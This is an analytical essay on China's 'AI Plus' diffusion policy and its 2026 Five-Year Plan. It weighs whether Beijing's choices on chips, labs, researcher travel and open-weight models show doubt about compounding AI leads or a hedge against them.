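Informed readers have given different accounts of the position on AGI in the State Council's AI Plus document, issued in August 2025. In October Jamestown wrote that the document had "codified AGI-linked targets into national modernization benchmarks". In January 2026 Gong Ke, who heads an institute on AI strategy at Nankai University, said in Davos that "you cannot find any words talking about AGI" in it, or about chips. He added that this did not mean the government failed to understand their importance, only that it put more emphasis on spreading AI. The transcript is in Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*.

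Gong is right about AGI, because the term 通用人工智能 does not appear in the Chinese text. The dispute over how to translate it therefore does not arise. Jamestown bases its AGI reading on other wording, mainly in two passages.

The State Council's targets are for AI agents, smart devices and similar applications to reach more than 70% of users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. For 2035 it gives only a general description of an "intelligent economy and intelligent society". None of the targets sets a level of ability that AI must reach, and China could meet the percentages with the models it already has. Jamestown argues that the State Council "effectively designated applied AGI" as a benchmark by making agents and large models the basis of the economy. That is true only if today's agents count as AGI, which would make the claim much less interesting.

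The other passage is about "AI-native" companies, which Jamestown describes as having "operating logics rooted in general intelligence". In the Chinese, their basic structure and operating logic are 基于人工智能, "based on artificial intelligence", and CSET's translators write "based on AI". Jamestown added the word "general". Without it, the passage is about companies that organise their work around AI, which a firm could do with a good chatbot and some automation.

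Gong is wrong about chips, since the document's ninth item calls for breakthroughs in AI chips and faster work on "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. The seventh supports basic theory, new model architectures and the exploration of several technical paths. The document also urges young researchers to explore AI's "no man's land" (无人区), the image Xi used in 2018. Jamestown is therefore right that the State Council wanted frontier research as well as wide use, and Gong overstates the contrast between the two.

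Gong may have misremembered a long document during a live discussion. The setting could also have influenced what he stressed. The panel was meant to promote AI Plus to an international audience, and a presenter from a Chinese state broadcaster moderated it. An emphasis on factories and hospitals is more reassuring to foreigners than an emphasis on chips. Geopolitechs says the panel broadly agreed that China does not treat AI as a race centred on AGI. But one speaker, Hisham Alrayes, who runs a financial group in Bahrain, praised China's serious desire "to win the race", apparently meaning the race to create economic value.

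Gong's remark about the government's understanding cannot come from the document, because it is about something the document leaves out. He presumably knows many officials, but he gave no source on the panel. There is other evidence that parts of the government were interested in AGI by then. The national key laboratory for 通用人工智能 was already two years old, and BIGAI says the Education Ministry had supported a programme, also launched in 2023, to train researchers in the field through a group of cooperating institutions.

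In August 2025, the State Council supported "multi-path technology exploration" (多路径技术探索) in AI Plus. The next national document, the Five-Year Plan of March 2026, named AGI (通用人工智能) and called for the country to "explore development paths" for it. The phrases are similar enough that the State Council may already have had AGI in mind as one possible goal when it issued AI Plus. It is also possible that it did not, and that scientists persuaded the planners in between. The Five-Year Plan makes Jamestown's claim about the government's interest in AGI more plausible, but not its reading of AI Plus, because the later document doesn't change what the earlier one said.

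### How to read the texts more carefully

Wang thinks that close reading of official language has become more useful under Xi, because foreigners have lost access to archives and policymaking bodies, and a 2021 data law limits what can leave China. Propaganda also gives a clearer signal than it used to. A 1975 CIA assessment called such reading imprecise but often the only way to follow events as they happened. It noted that the Party's newspaper had once published two opposing articles in the same issue.

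A sentence from the Politburo outweighs any number of articles by local officials, so a careful reader starts by ranking the source. Wang gives four marks of a genuine Party formula: officials repeat it word for word, it comes from a top leader or institution, Party documents distribute it, and it often reconciles two aims that seem to conflict. He warns that how often a phrase appears in a speech is a poor guide to its importance, so it hardly matters that one specialist counted 30 mentions of AI in the Five-Year Plan and another counted 52.

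By Wang's test, the Plan's phrase on AGI clearly comes from an authoritative source, but it is less certain that officials are repeating it. Chongqing's draft plan for the same five years does not use 通用人工智能 (AGI) in any of its headings. That draft may still change, and a document's rank depends partly on whether it has been adopted. NPC Observer's *15th Five Year Plan Draft* (2026) reproduces the version submitted to the national legislature and carries a notice that the adopted text published by Xinhua takes precedence. An analyst who quotes the draft therefore has to check that the sentence is also in the adopted text.

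What drafters change between editions is often more informative than what they keep. China Electronics News (2026) traces one such change. The State Council's 2025 document was about "deepening the implementation" of AI Plus. In December 2025 the Party's annual economic conference called for the first time for "deepening and expanding" it (深化拓展), and the premier's work report and the Five-Year Plan then used the same words. This repetition shows that the leaders had agreed to go further with adoption, but not what they expected AI to become.

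A change in wording can also suggest caution. AI Plus asked for faster "engineering execution" of ultra-large computing clusters, while the Five-Year Plan uses the verb 论证, which here means to examine the case for building them. A chip shortage might explain the change, and China Electronics News admits that computing power is still not quite sufficient. But the two documents have different purposes, and planners routinely study large projects before approving them.

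The strongest check on official texts is to compare them with funding, chips and promotion rules. After the Politburo mentioned 通用人工智能 in 2023, the industry ministry included it in a funding round that also covered the metaverse. ChinaTalk reports that the projects planned data centres with 1,024 graphics chips by 2025, about 1% of the size of the 100,000-chip clusters that American companies were building. Despite the new wording, the spending was far too small for a race to AGI.

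The promotion rules are less one-sided. AI Plus encourages universities to count open-source contributions as staff achievements, which gives researchers a practical reason to follow Xi's line on openness. The Five-Year Plan makes new technologies and products an important basis for performance reviews and professional titles, and calls for users and the market to judge applied research. Both measures reward people who ship products. But the Plan says basic research should be judged by its originality and academic value, so a scientist with an unusual route to AGI could still build a career on it.

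### What careful reading cannot reveal

China's spending and its use of chips are also open to more than one explanation. ChinaTalk's sceptic notes that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several very large clusters, but spread them over many small ones. He concludes that nobody believed in AGI strongly enough to bring them together. The believer replies that export controls kept China from getting the advanced chips it would need. China's third national chip fund, worth $47 billion, would make sense for economic or military reasons even if its leaders gave no thought to AGI.

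Official texts also leave out the internal debate that came before them. If a Politburo member warned that American AI might soon improve itself and lost the argument, the published wording would not show it. Officials could be discussing this possibility in papers that outsiders never see.

Official texts are hardest to interpret when a government conceals what it believes. If a government believed that the first country to automate AI research would keep and extend its lead, it would have good reason to say nothing, because saying so might bring tighter American chip controls. Until it acted on that belief, its public texts could look the same as those of a government with no view on the question. Action would be easier to detect, since it would take chips, electricity and researchers on a scale that is difficult to hide. Xi may well have no view on the question, though all these methods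 assume that he has one.

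## Whether the diffusion policy shows doubt about compounding leads or a hedge against them

Official texts are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders believe, so the leaders' decisions matter more. Their biggest decision about AI has been to spread its use through the AI Plus policy. Many Western analysts take this policy as a sign that Beijing does not expect a lead in AI to grow by itself. But a government that half expected a lead to grow that way could have chosen the same policy, and so could one that had never considered the question.

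### What AI Plus orders

The State Council released its AI Plus policy on August 26, 2025, directing ministries and local governments to build AI into science, industry, consumption, public well-being, governance and international cooperation. The policy aims for the adoption rate of "new-generation intelligent terminals, agents and other applications" to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It is modeled on Internet Plus, a 2015 campaign that helped bring restaurants, taxis and shops online. AI was only the 11th item in Internet Plus, according to Geopolitechs, which published an English text of AI Plus.

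The document does not say whether its percentage targets refer to people, firms or devices. The terminals it lists include cars, phones and computers with built-in AI, so China could get much of the way to 70% as people replace their old phones. Chen Yixin's figure of more than 500 million users of AI products in June 2026 is about 36% of the population. If the target refers to people using such products, the share has to nearly double by 2027.

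Matt Sheehan, in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, argues that the plan's numerical targets matter less than the message to officials that the leadership wants AI projects and will reward people who start them. After the 2017 AI plan, a branch of the Beijing police spent 2.75 million yuan on software that tracks people, and a development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan into an AI investment fund. AI Plus has had a similar effect. Chongqing brought the 70% target forward and set its own target of 80% for 2027, and MIIT's joint plan for manufacturing calls for 1,000 model enterprises.

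### Five explanations

Beijing could have put diffusion first for any of these reasons:

1. **Doubt.** Leaders think a lead in AI is unlikely to grow by itself, so reaching the frontier first is not worth a large sacrifice elsewhere.
2. **Hedge.** Leaders think leads may compound. They keep enough frontier research going to stay in contention, and diffusion pays off either way.
3. **Scarce chips.** Leaders would put more into the frontier if China had enough advanced chips, and diffusion is the best use of what it has.
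4. **Domestic aims.** Leaders want growth and relief for an ageing workforce, and would choose diffusion whatever they thought about leads.
5. **A road to AGI.** Leaders expect wide use of AI to supply the data and practical problems from which general AI will come, so diffusion is itself frontier work.

Several of these can be true at once, and different parts of the government may hold different views.

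### The case for doubt

Di Dongsheng, a professor of international relations at Renmin University in Beijing, makes the clearest Chinese case for doubting that a lead in AI will compound. He often exchanges views with officials at the planning agency and the Foreign Ministry. In a September 2025 essay, he writes that many Americans expect large models to reach a "singularity", after which a superintelligence would evolve faster and faster and give its owner a crushing advantage. He thinks AI may keep getting closer to that point without ever reaching it. He compares American developers to Daoists seeking immortality and Chinese AI to a skilled craftsman who keeps refining his trade.

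Most of Di's evidence is financial. He compares the AI boom to the internet bubble of the late 1990s and expects a crash between 2026 and 2030. A crash would slow American spending, but it would not show that leads don't compound, just as the crash of 2001 did not show that the internet was unimportant. He also reports that some firms found AI-written code less efficient than their programmers' own work. That point is weaker now, since Anthropic and MiniMax both said in 2026 that AI was writing about 80% of their code.

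Di still thinks being early matters. He wants China to win foreign markets with a "land-grabbing" mentality, even at a loss, because he expects supremacy in AI to depend on data from billions of people and on attracting talent. A lead of this kind would also compound, with users rather than self-improving models widening the gap.

Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, has similarly contrasted an American search for AGI with a Chinese interest in practical uses. Huawei sells chips and equipment for those uses, so he has a commercial reason to favour them. The contrast is also only about priorities, so it doesn't settle whether a lead would grow.

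Chan gives three reasons for Beijing's apparent lack of interest in a race to AGI. Chinese experts are unsure that today's methods lead to AGI, they do not assume the winner takes everything, and policymakers treat AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet. As he puts it, nobody "won" the internet. On the second point, he quotes two speakers at the AGI-Next meeting. Citing electric vehicles and manufacturing, Yao Shunyu said Chinese teams can quickly replicate a technical path, and sometimes do better, once somebody has shown it works. Yang Qiang pointed to WeChat, which came after the American internet companies and became a world-class product.

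These are good examples of catching up, but they are weak evidence against the American argument that AI, unlike earlier technologies such as electric cars, speeds up its own development. Rebecca Arcesati also disagrees with part of Chan's account, writing in *China’s next five-year bet on AI* that the leadership regards AI as "unlike any other general-purpose technology".

Kristy Loke and Cambridge professor Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argue in The Wire China that China is not racing to AGI. They report that most of its influential policy advisers see current AI as a promising but probably inadequate step towards AGI. Sheehan quotes a Chinese security scholar who wrote on WeChat: "The next stage of generative AI isn't AGI. It's application scenarios!"

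Most of this is doubt about timing or method. An adviser who thinks AGI is 20 years away may still believe that whoever gets there first will stay ahead. Of the arguments above, only Di's and Yao's are directly about whether a lead would last.

Rinehart reports that at an event in Washington in 2025, Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University asked why the American lead had not been more destabilising. Krejsa thought that if Xi believed what some frontier labs were saying, he would find even a tenuous American lead nearly intolerable. Beijing's relative calm suggests that Xi doubted a runaway lead would come within a few years, unless he thought he could do nothing about one.

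### The cases for the other four

Few writers explicitly argue that the policy is a hedge. Qian's view of Beijing as merely "AGI-curious" comes closest. The best evidence for a hedge is that AI Plus itself supports both adoption and research on several technical paths to better AI. Sheehan raises the possibility, which he credits to the China analyst Julian Gewirtz, that the public emphasis on applications is a smoke screen for a hidden AGI effort. That would differ from a hedge because the government would be putting most of its effort into AGI and concealing it. Sheehan does not rule this out, but he notes that AI Plus will be the Party's largest push to direct China's scarce money, chips and talent, and that it directs them towards applications.

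The believer in ChinaTalk's staged debate explains the diffusion policy by a shortage of chips. This could explain AI Plus even though an economy in which 90% of people or firms used AI agents would need enormous computing power. The largest training runs depend on many powerful processors working closely together, whereas a company can serve users on weaker ones. A country that is short of advanced chips but can make ordinary ones therefore has a reason to favour diffusion.

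The text of AI Plus best supports the domestic explanation. The State Council wants AI used in dangerous jobs, jobs short of workers, elderly care and local clinics. Loke and Ó hÉigeartaigh say AI adoption is meant to help China move away from an economy based on low-cost exports. Arcesati adds that Beijing expects AI to raise productivity and help the country cope with an ageing population.

AI Plus also asks officials to assess the risk to employment and to steer innovation towards areas that create jobs. It was the highest-level document Sheehan had seen that dealt directly with unemployment from AI. He links the concern to protests against robotaxis by taxi and ride-hailing drivers in Wuhan. Whatever it believes about AGI, a government facing both a shrinking workforce and youth unemployment above 17% has reasons to speed up automation in some places and slow it down in others.

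CSET is the main advocate of the view that diffusion can lead to AGI, which it argues in its study of Wuhan. The State Council's text is compatible with this view, since it calls for the needs of new applications to guide further breakthroughs, and for datasets built around real uses, with payments for those who supply the data. But improving a product through use is ordinary engineering, and the State Council does not say in the text that the process will end in AGI.

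Sia and Yang (2025), in *The Nation Sets the Tone for “AI Plus”*, a Chinese article for the technology site Synced, cite METR's finding that the length of task AI agents can complete doubles about every seven months. They write that if this continued, 90% adoption by 2030 would follow almost naturally. On this view, better models drive diffusion, so a country that fell far behind at the frontier would struggle to meet its adoption targets without foreign models.

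### Why a doubter and a believer can make the same choice

An invented example shows why AI Plus alone cannot reveal what leaders think about compounding leads. Suppose a government can move 10 units of money and effort from diffusion to frontier research. If the units stay in diffusion, they return 20. If they move, the expected return is

*p* × Δ*q* × *V*

where *p* is the chance that leads compound, Δ*q* is the added chance of staying in contention, and *V* is the value of staying in contention if leads do compound. Let *V* be 2,000, or 100 times what the units earn in diffusion.

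- **A doubter** thinks the extra effort would help a lot (Δ*q* = 0.2) but sees only a 2% chance that leads compound. The return is 0.02 × 0.2 × 2,000 = 8.
- **A believer short of chips** sees a 50% chance that leads compound but thinks the extra effort would barely help, because researchers would have nothing to run their experiments on (Δ*q* = 0.008). The return is 0.5 × 0.008 × 2,000 = 8.

Both leaders would get less than 20 from the frontier, so both choose diffusion. While chips are this scarce, a leader's belief about compounding doesn't change the choice in the example, because even one who was certain that leads compound would get only 16 from the frontier.

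The believer and the doubter choose differently only when chips become easier to get. If the believer's Δ*q* also rises to 0.2, the return becomes 0.5 × 0.2 × 2,000 = 200, ten times the return from diffusion. The doubter still gets 8 and stays with diffusion. The believer would switch as soon as Δ*q* passed 0.02, which could happen before the shortage ended.

Even when chips are plentiful, domestic aims can hide whether Beijing doubts that leads compound or is hedging against them. If diffusion returned 250 because the country badly needed the growth, someone who believes leads compound would still choose it. If diffusion is also a road to AGI, effort spent on it would itself raise the chance of staying in contention. The useful evidence is therefore what Beijing does when advanced chips become easier to get.

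| Explanation | What Beijing should do when advanced chips become easier to get |
|---|---|
| Doubt | Allow some imports if users need them, without shifting effort to the frontier |
| Hedge | Send the best chips to frontier labs first and keep several approaches going |
| Scarce chips | Take as many as it can and move effort to the frontier |
| Domestic aims | Weigh the benefit to users against the harm to Chinese chipmakers |
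| A road to AGI | Spread the chips widely and feed the resulting data back to the labs |

### Nvidia's H20 and H200

In the summer of 2025 Washington let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a weaker chip designed for China to comply with the export controls. Chinese regulators questioned the company about security risks and discouraged firms from buying it. Their response is weak evidence of what Beijing thought about frontier AI, because the H20 was much better suited to running models than to training them.

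The H200 is a better test because it is a powerful training chip. In December 2025 Donald Trump said that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 the US Commerce Department began to review applications case by case. The licence conditions included outside testing and a limit on shipments to China and Macau of half the quantity sold to American customers (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, 2026). The chip shortage had not ended, but it had eased more than at any time since the first controls.

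Beijing then became the main obstacle. Chinese customs told agents that the chips could not enter, according to TRT World. On January 28 officials approved more than 400,000 for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to *China approves import of high-end Nvidia AI chips* (Edwards, 2026), which cites Reuters. Few chips arrived despite this apparent change of policy. In May Quartz (2026) found that Beijing's hesitation had stalled every sale. In July Jeffrey Kessler, a senior official at the US Commerce Department, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026).

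By August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Together that is about 5% of the number approved in January. In November CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, enough for six clusters of 100,000 chips. On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of that generation to China but gave no reason, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

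Chinese companies faced a real shortage. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the mainland, three times the price a year earlier. If Beijing favoured diffusion only because it lacked chips, it should have released the stockpile. Scarcity limits Chinese labs, but it cannot fully explain the policy, because Beijing chose to keep part of the shortage in place.

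The way officials rationed the chips looks more like a hedge. According to CNA, citing The Information, officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek in July that they could buy limited numbers for training, but wanted them to run finished models on Chinese processors. The total could be fewer than 200,000 chips. Before the imports began, Arcesati had described a similar mixture of foreign chips for the most advanced tasks and a protected market in which Huawei could catch up. Officials would have had little reason to reserve the best chips for training if they had no interest in the frontier.

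The same rationing would also serve the domestic aim of protecting Chinese chipmakers. Beijing may have feared that Washington would cut off supplies again after Chinese companies had come to rely on them. A leader who doubts that AI leads compound could share that fear, since factories and hospitals also need a reliable supply of chips. The H200 decisions are therefore consistent with doubt about compounding leads, a hedge against them, and domestic aims. Chip scarcity alone explains the decisions poorly, and they fit very poorly with a leader who expects the decisive contest within a year or two.

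The mainland figures leave out chips kept elsewhere. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of each company's American-licensed allowance must stay outside the mainland. It puts the allowance at up to 100,000 chips, while Quartz gives 75,000. Chinese companies can train models in foreign data centres, so a chip that never enters China may still help a Chinese lab. This route became less secure in November, when Washington restricted remote access to some advanced chips. If Beijing saw foreign data centres as a substitute, its refusal to release the Hong Kong stockpile that same month is harder to explain.

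### Money for chips and laboratories

Beijing has been far more generous to its chip industry. Arcesati cites a Bloomberg report that the government planned up to 500 billion yuan in additional subsidies for semiconductor companies. That would be ten times DeepSeek's first outside funding round, only part of which came from the state.

In the example, a believer in compounding leads should spend on chips first, because chips raise the value of all later spending on the frontier. But a doubter also needs chips to run AI in factories, and a government worried about American pressure needs them for its phones and weapons. Chip subsidies therefore fit all five explanations and do little to show which is right.

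Laboratory funding would be more informative, but less of it is visible. Chan's study of China's industrial policy finds that state-backed labs such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory play a key role in basic research, technical standards and training. It also lists a general AI institute in Chongqing and a new AGI centre at the University of Science and Technology of China, alongside the better-known BIGAI. This looks like a modest hedge spread across cities and methods, but it could also be the usual local response to a national priority, in which every ambitious city wants an institute named after that priority.

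Private money was also scarce when the State Council drew up AI Plus. *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy* (Singer, 2025) reports that venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by nearly half in early 2025. By Sheehan's figures, investment in Chinese AI companies fell from about $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024, while investment elsewhere rose to around $100 billion in the first eight months or so of 2025. Local governments were short of cash too. Even a firm believer in compounding leads would have struggled to fund an American-style build-up.

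Singer expects AI Plus to fall short for the same reason. A hospital needs months or years of development to fit AI into its work, and investors were unwilling to wait. His argument gives reason to doubt that Beijing chose diffusion because it was cheap, since spreading AI through traditional industries is also expensive. It looks cheap in the government's budget only if companies pay for most of it.

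Funding for the leading AI companies has since recovered. DeepSeek's round, worth about $7 billion, came close to the whole sector's total for 2024. A national AI fund took part, which is more direct support for a frontier lab than a pure diffusion policy would require, though that support is still tiny next to the planned chip subsidies.

### Limits on researchers' travel

Beijing has become much more protective of the people who build frontier models. Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that leading AI staff at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed permission to travel abroad. By September the rule covered the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). China had long applied such limits to nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers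 and managers of state companies. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports that wider rules took effect on September 15, allowing the authorities to stop people from leaving if they endanger industrial or technological security.

The restrictions don't fit a simple version of the internet comparison, in which no country wins and the technology's value lies in its use. If that were all Beijing believed, it would have little reason to guard researchers' know-how like nuclear secrets. The policy implies that their knowledge is valuable, that rivals could use it, and that it can leave the country with them.

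The travel rules do not show that Beijing expects leads to compound. A government would protect know-how in any industry where it had begun to catch up, and the rules cover chip executives as well as AI researchers. The timing also suggests a more ordinary worry about losing technology and talent. Meta had bought the Chinese-founded AI company Manus for $2 billion, and Beijing ordered it to undo the deal. Bloomberg's sources did not tie the rules directly to that case, but officials had become more worried about such losses after it.

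The rules bear most directly on the premise that rivals cannot copy a gain in time. Beijing would not need to keep its researchers at home if it thought that rivals could never copy a leader's methods, and doing so would achieve little if copying were always quick and easy. The rules make most sense if a lead is worth having but would be lost without protection. Beijing could believe that whether it doubts that leads compound or is hedging in case they do.

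### Open-weight models

For most of this period Beijing encouraged Chinese labs to publish their models' weights, a sign by Chan's test that it was not racing. But the test is weaker for a country that is behind and has less to hide. American labs learn little that they need from a Chinese model several months behind their own, but a free model takes customers from them and wins users abroad. Di calls this "encircling the cities from the countryside", after Mao's strategy of building strength in rural areas before taking the cities. He thinks Chinese open models keep frustrating American hopes of a monopoly. If he is right, a government that believed in compounding leads could also favour open weights, because lower American revenue would mean fewer American chips.

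So the better test is what Beijing does as its models catch up, and in July 2026 it began to reconsider how freely to share them. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report, says officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access. Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies* says the limits could cover open-weight models and unreleased systems. Officials also discussed treating the theft or leak of AI technology as a national security offence and restricting who could invest in AI start-ups.

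It was unclear whether or when the government would act. That month in Shanghai, lab leaders told the Asia Society's delegates they felt no official pressure to close their models. Xi endorsed open source at the same conference, nine days after the Reuters report. A ministry that wants to protect technology could easily disagree with a leader who wants influence in developing countries. Beijing might also close only its most dangerous models.

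The reported motive was cyber security. Officials feared that the United States would use Anthropic's Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese software, and Washington had barred foreigners from the model in June. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360, said that China should build its own equivalent. This fear concerns what one model can do now, whether or not it helps to build the next. But it pushes policy towards secrecy and a stronger frontier effort, as belief in a compounding lead does.

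### The missing AGI project

The most direct sign that Beijing expected leads to compound would be a national programme that put researchers and chips under one command. Loke and Ó hÉigeartaigh saw no evidence of one in 2025, and Chan saw none in early 2026.

The Five-Year Plan gives central planners more say over where data centres go, but mainly to curb waste, according to DigiChina's forum. It also encourages companies to move to public cloud services. About 28% of companies in China use these services, compared with about 60% in the United States. These measures would help spread AI, and they leave the chips with companies such as Alibaba and Huawei.

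China could have a secret AGI programme, and the lack of any mention in public documents is only weak evidence against one. Chan replies that a government hiding its interest in AGI would probably stop its most famous founders from talking about it. The chips in Hong Kong are better evidence against a large secret programme. Its managers would need training chips more than anything else, and they could have obtained them legally under the name of an approved internet company. This evidence doesn't rule out a smaller project that ran on Chinese chips.

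China's lack of a central AGI project is consistent with doubt about compounding leads, with a focus on domestic aims, and with the view that diffusion is a road to AGI. It is also consistent with a hedge, because several competing labs may be a better bet than one national project when nobody knows which approach will work. A chip shortage should favor a central project, since a government with few chips gains most by pooling them. China has instead spread its chips across many companies and cities, which suggests that scarcity alone is not driving the policy.

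### Belief with a long timetable

Beijing's conduct over the H200 is strong evidence against the view that its leaders expect AI to improve itself soon and the country ahead at that moment to stay ahead. Leaders who believed this would accept two years of dependence on Nvidia to avoid permanent dependence on the United States.

Leaders who believed that leads would compound, but only in the 2030s, might reasonably fear that large imports of American chips would take customers from Huawei and leave China weaker when the contest became decisive. In the example, importing the chips would raise Δ*q* today and lower it later. Such leaders would subsidise chipmakers, ration imports, guard researchers and fund several laboratories cheaply, while using AI to strengthen the economy that pays for all of it, which is very close to what Beijing has done.

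A government that doubted compounding leads but wanted growth and self-reliance would do nearly all of the same things as one hedging against them. Domestic aims are enough to explain AI Plus without any theory of AGI. It is unclear whether the small frontier effort alongside it is a deliberate hedge or ordinary industrial policy. The reservation of the best chips for training, the state money put into DeepSeek and the talks about closing the strongest models slightly favour a hedge.

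China's use of its own chips should be a clearer test than its use of Nvidia's, because Chinese chips do not add to dependence on the United States. As Huawei makes more of its systems, a government that believes leads compound but has been willing to wait should start sending large numbers of them to a few frontier labs for training. A government that doubts leads compound would have little reason to favour those labs over the cloud companies that run AI for factories, hospitals and city governments.
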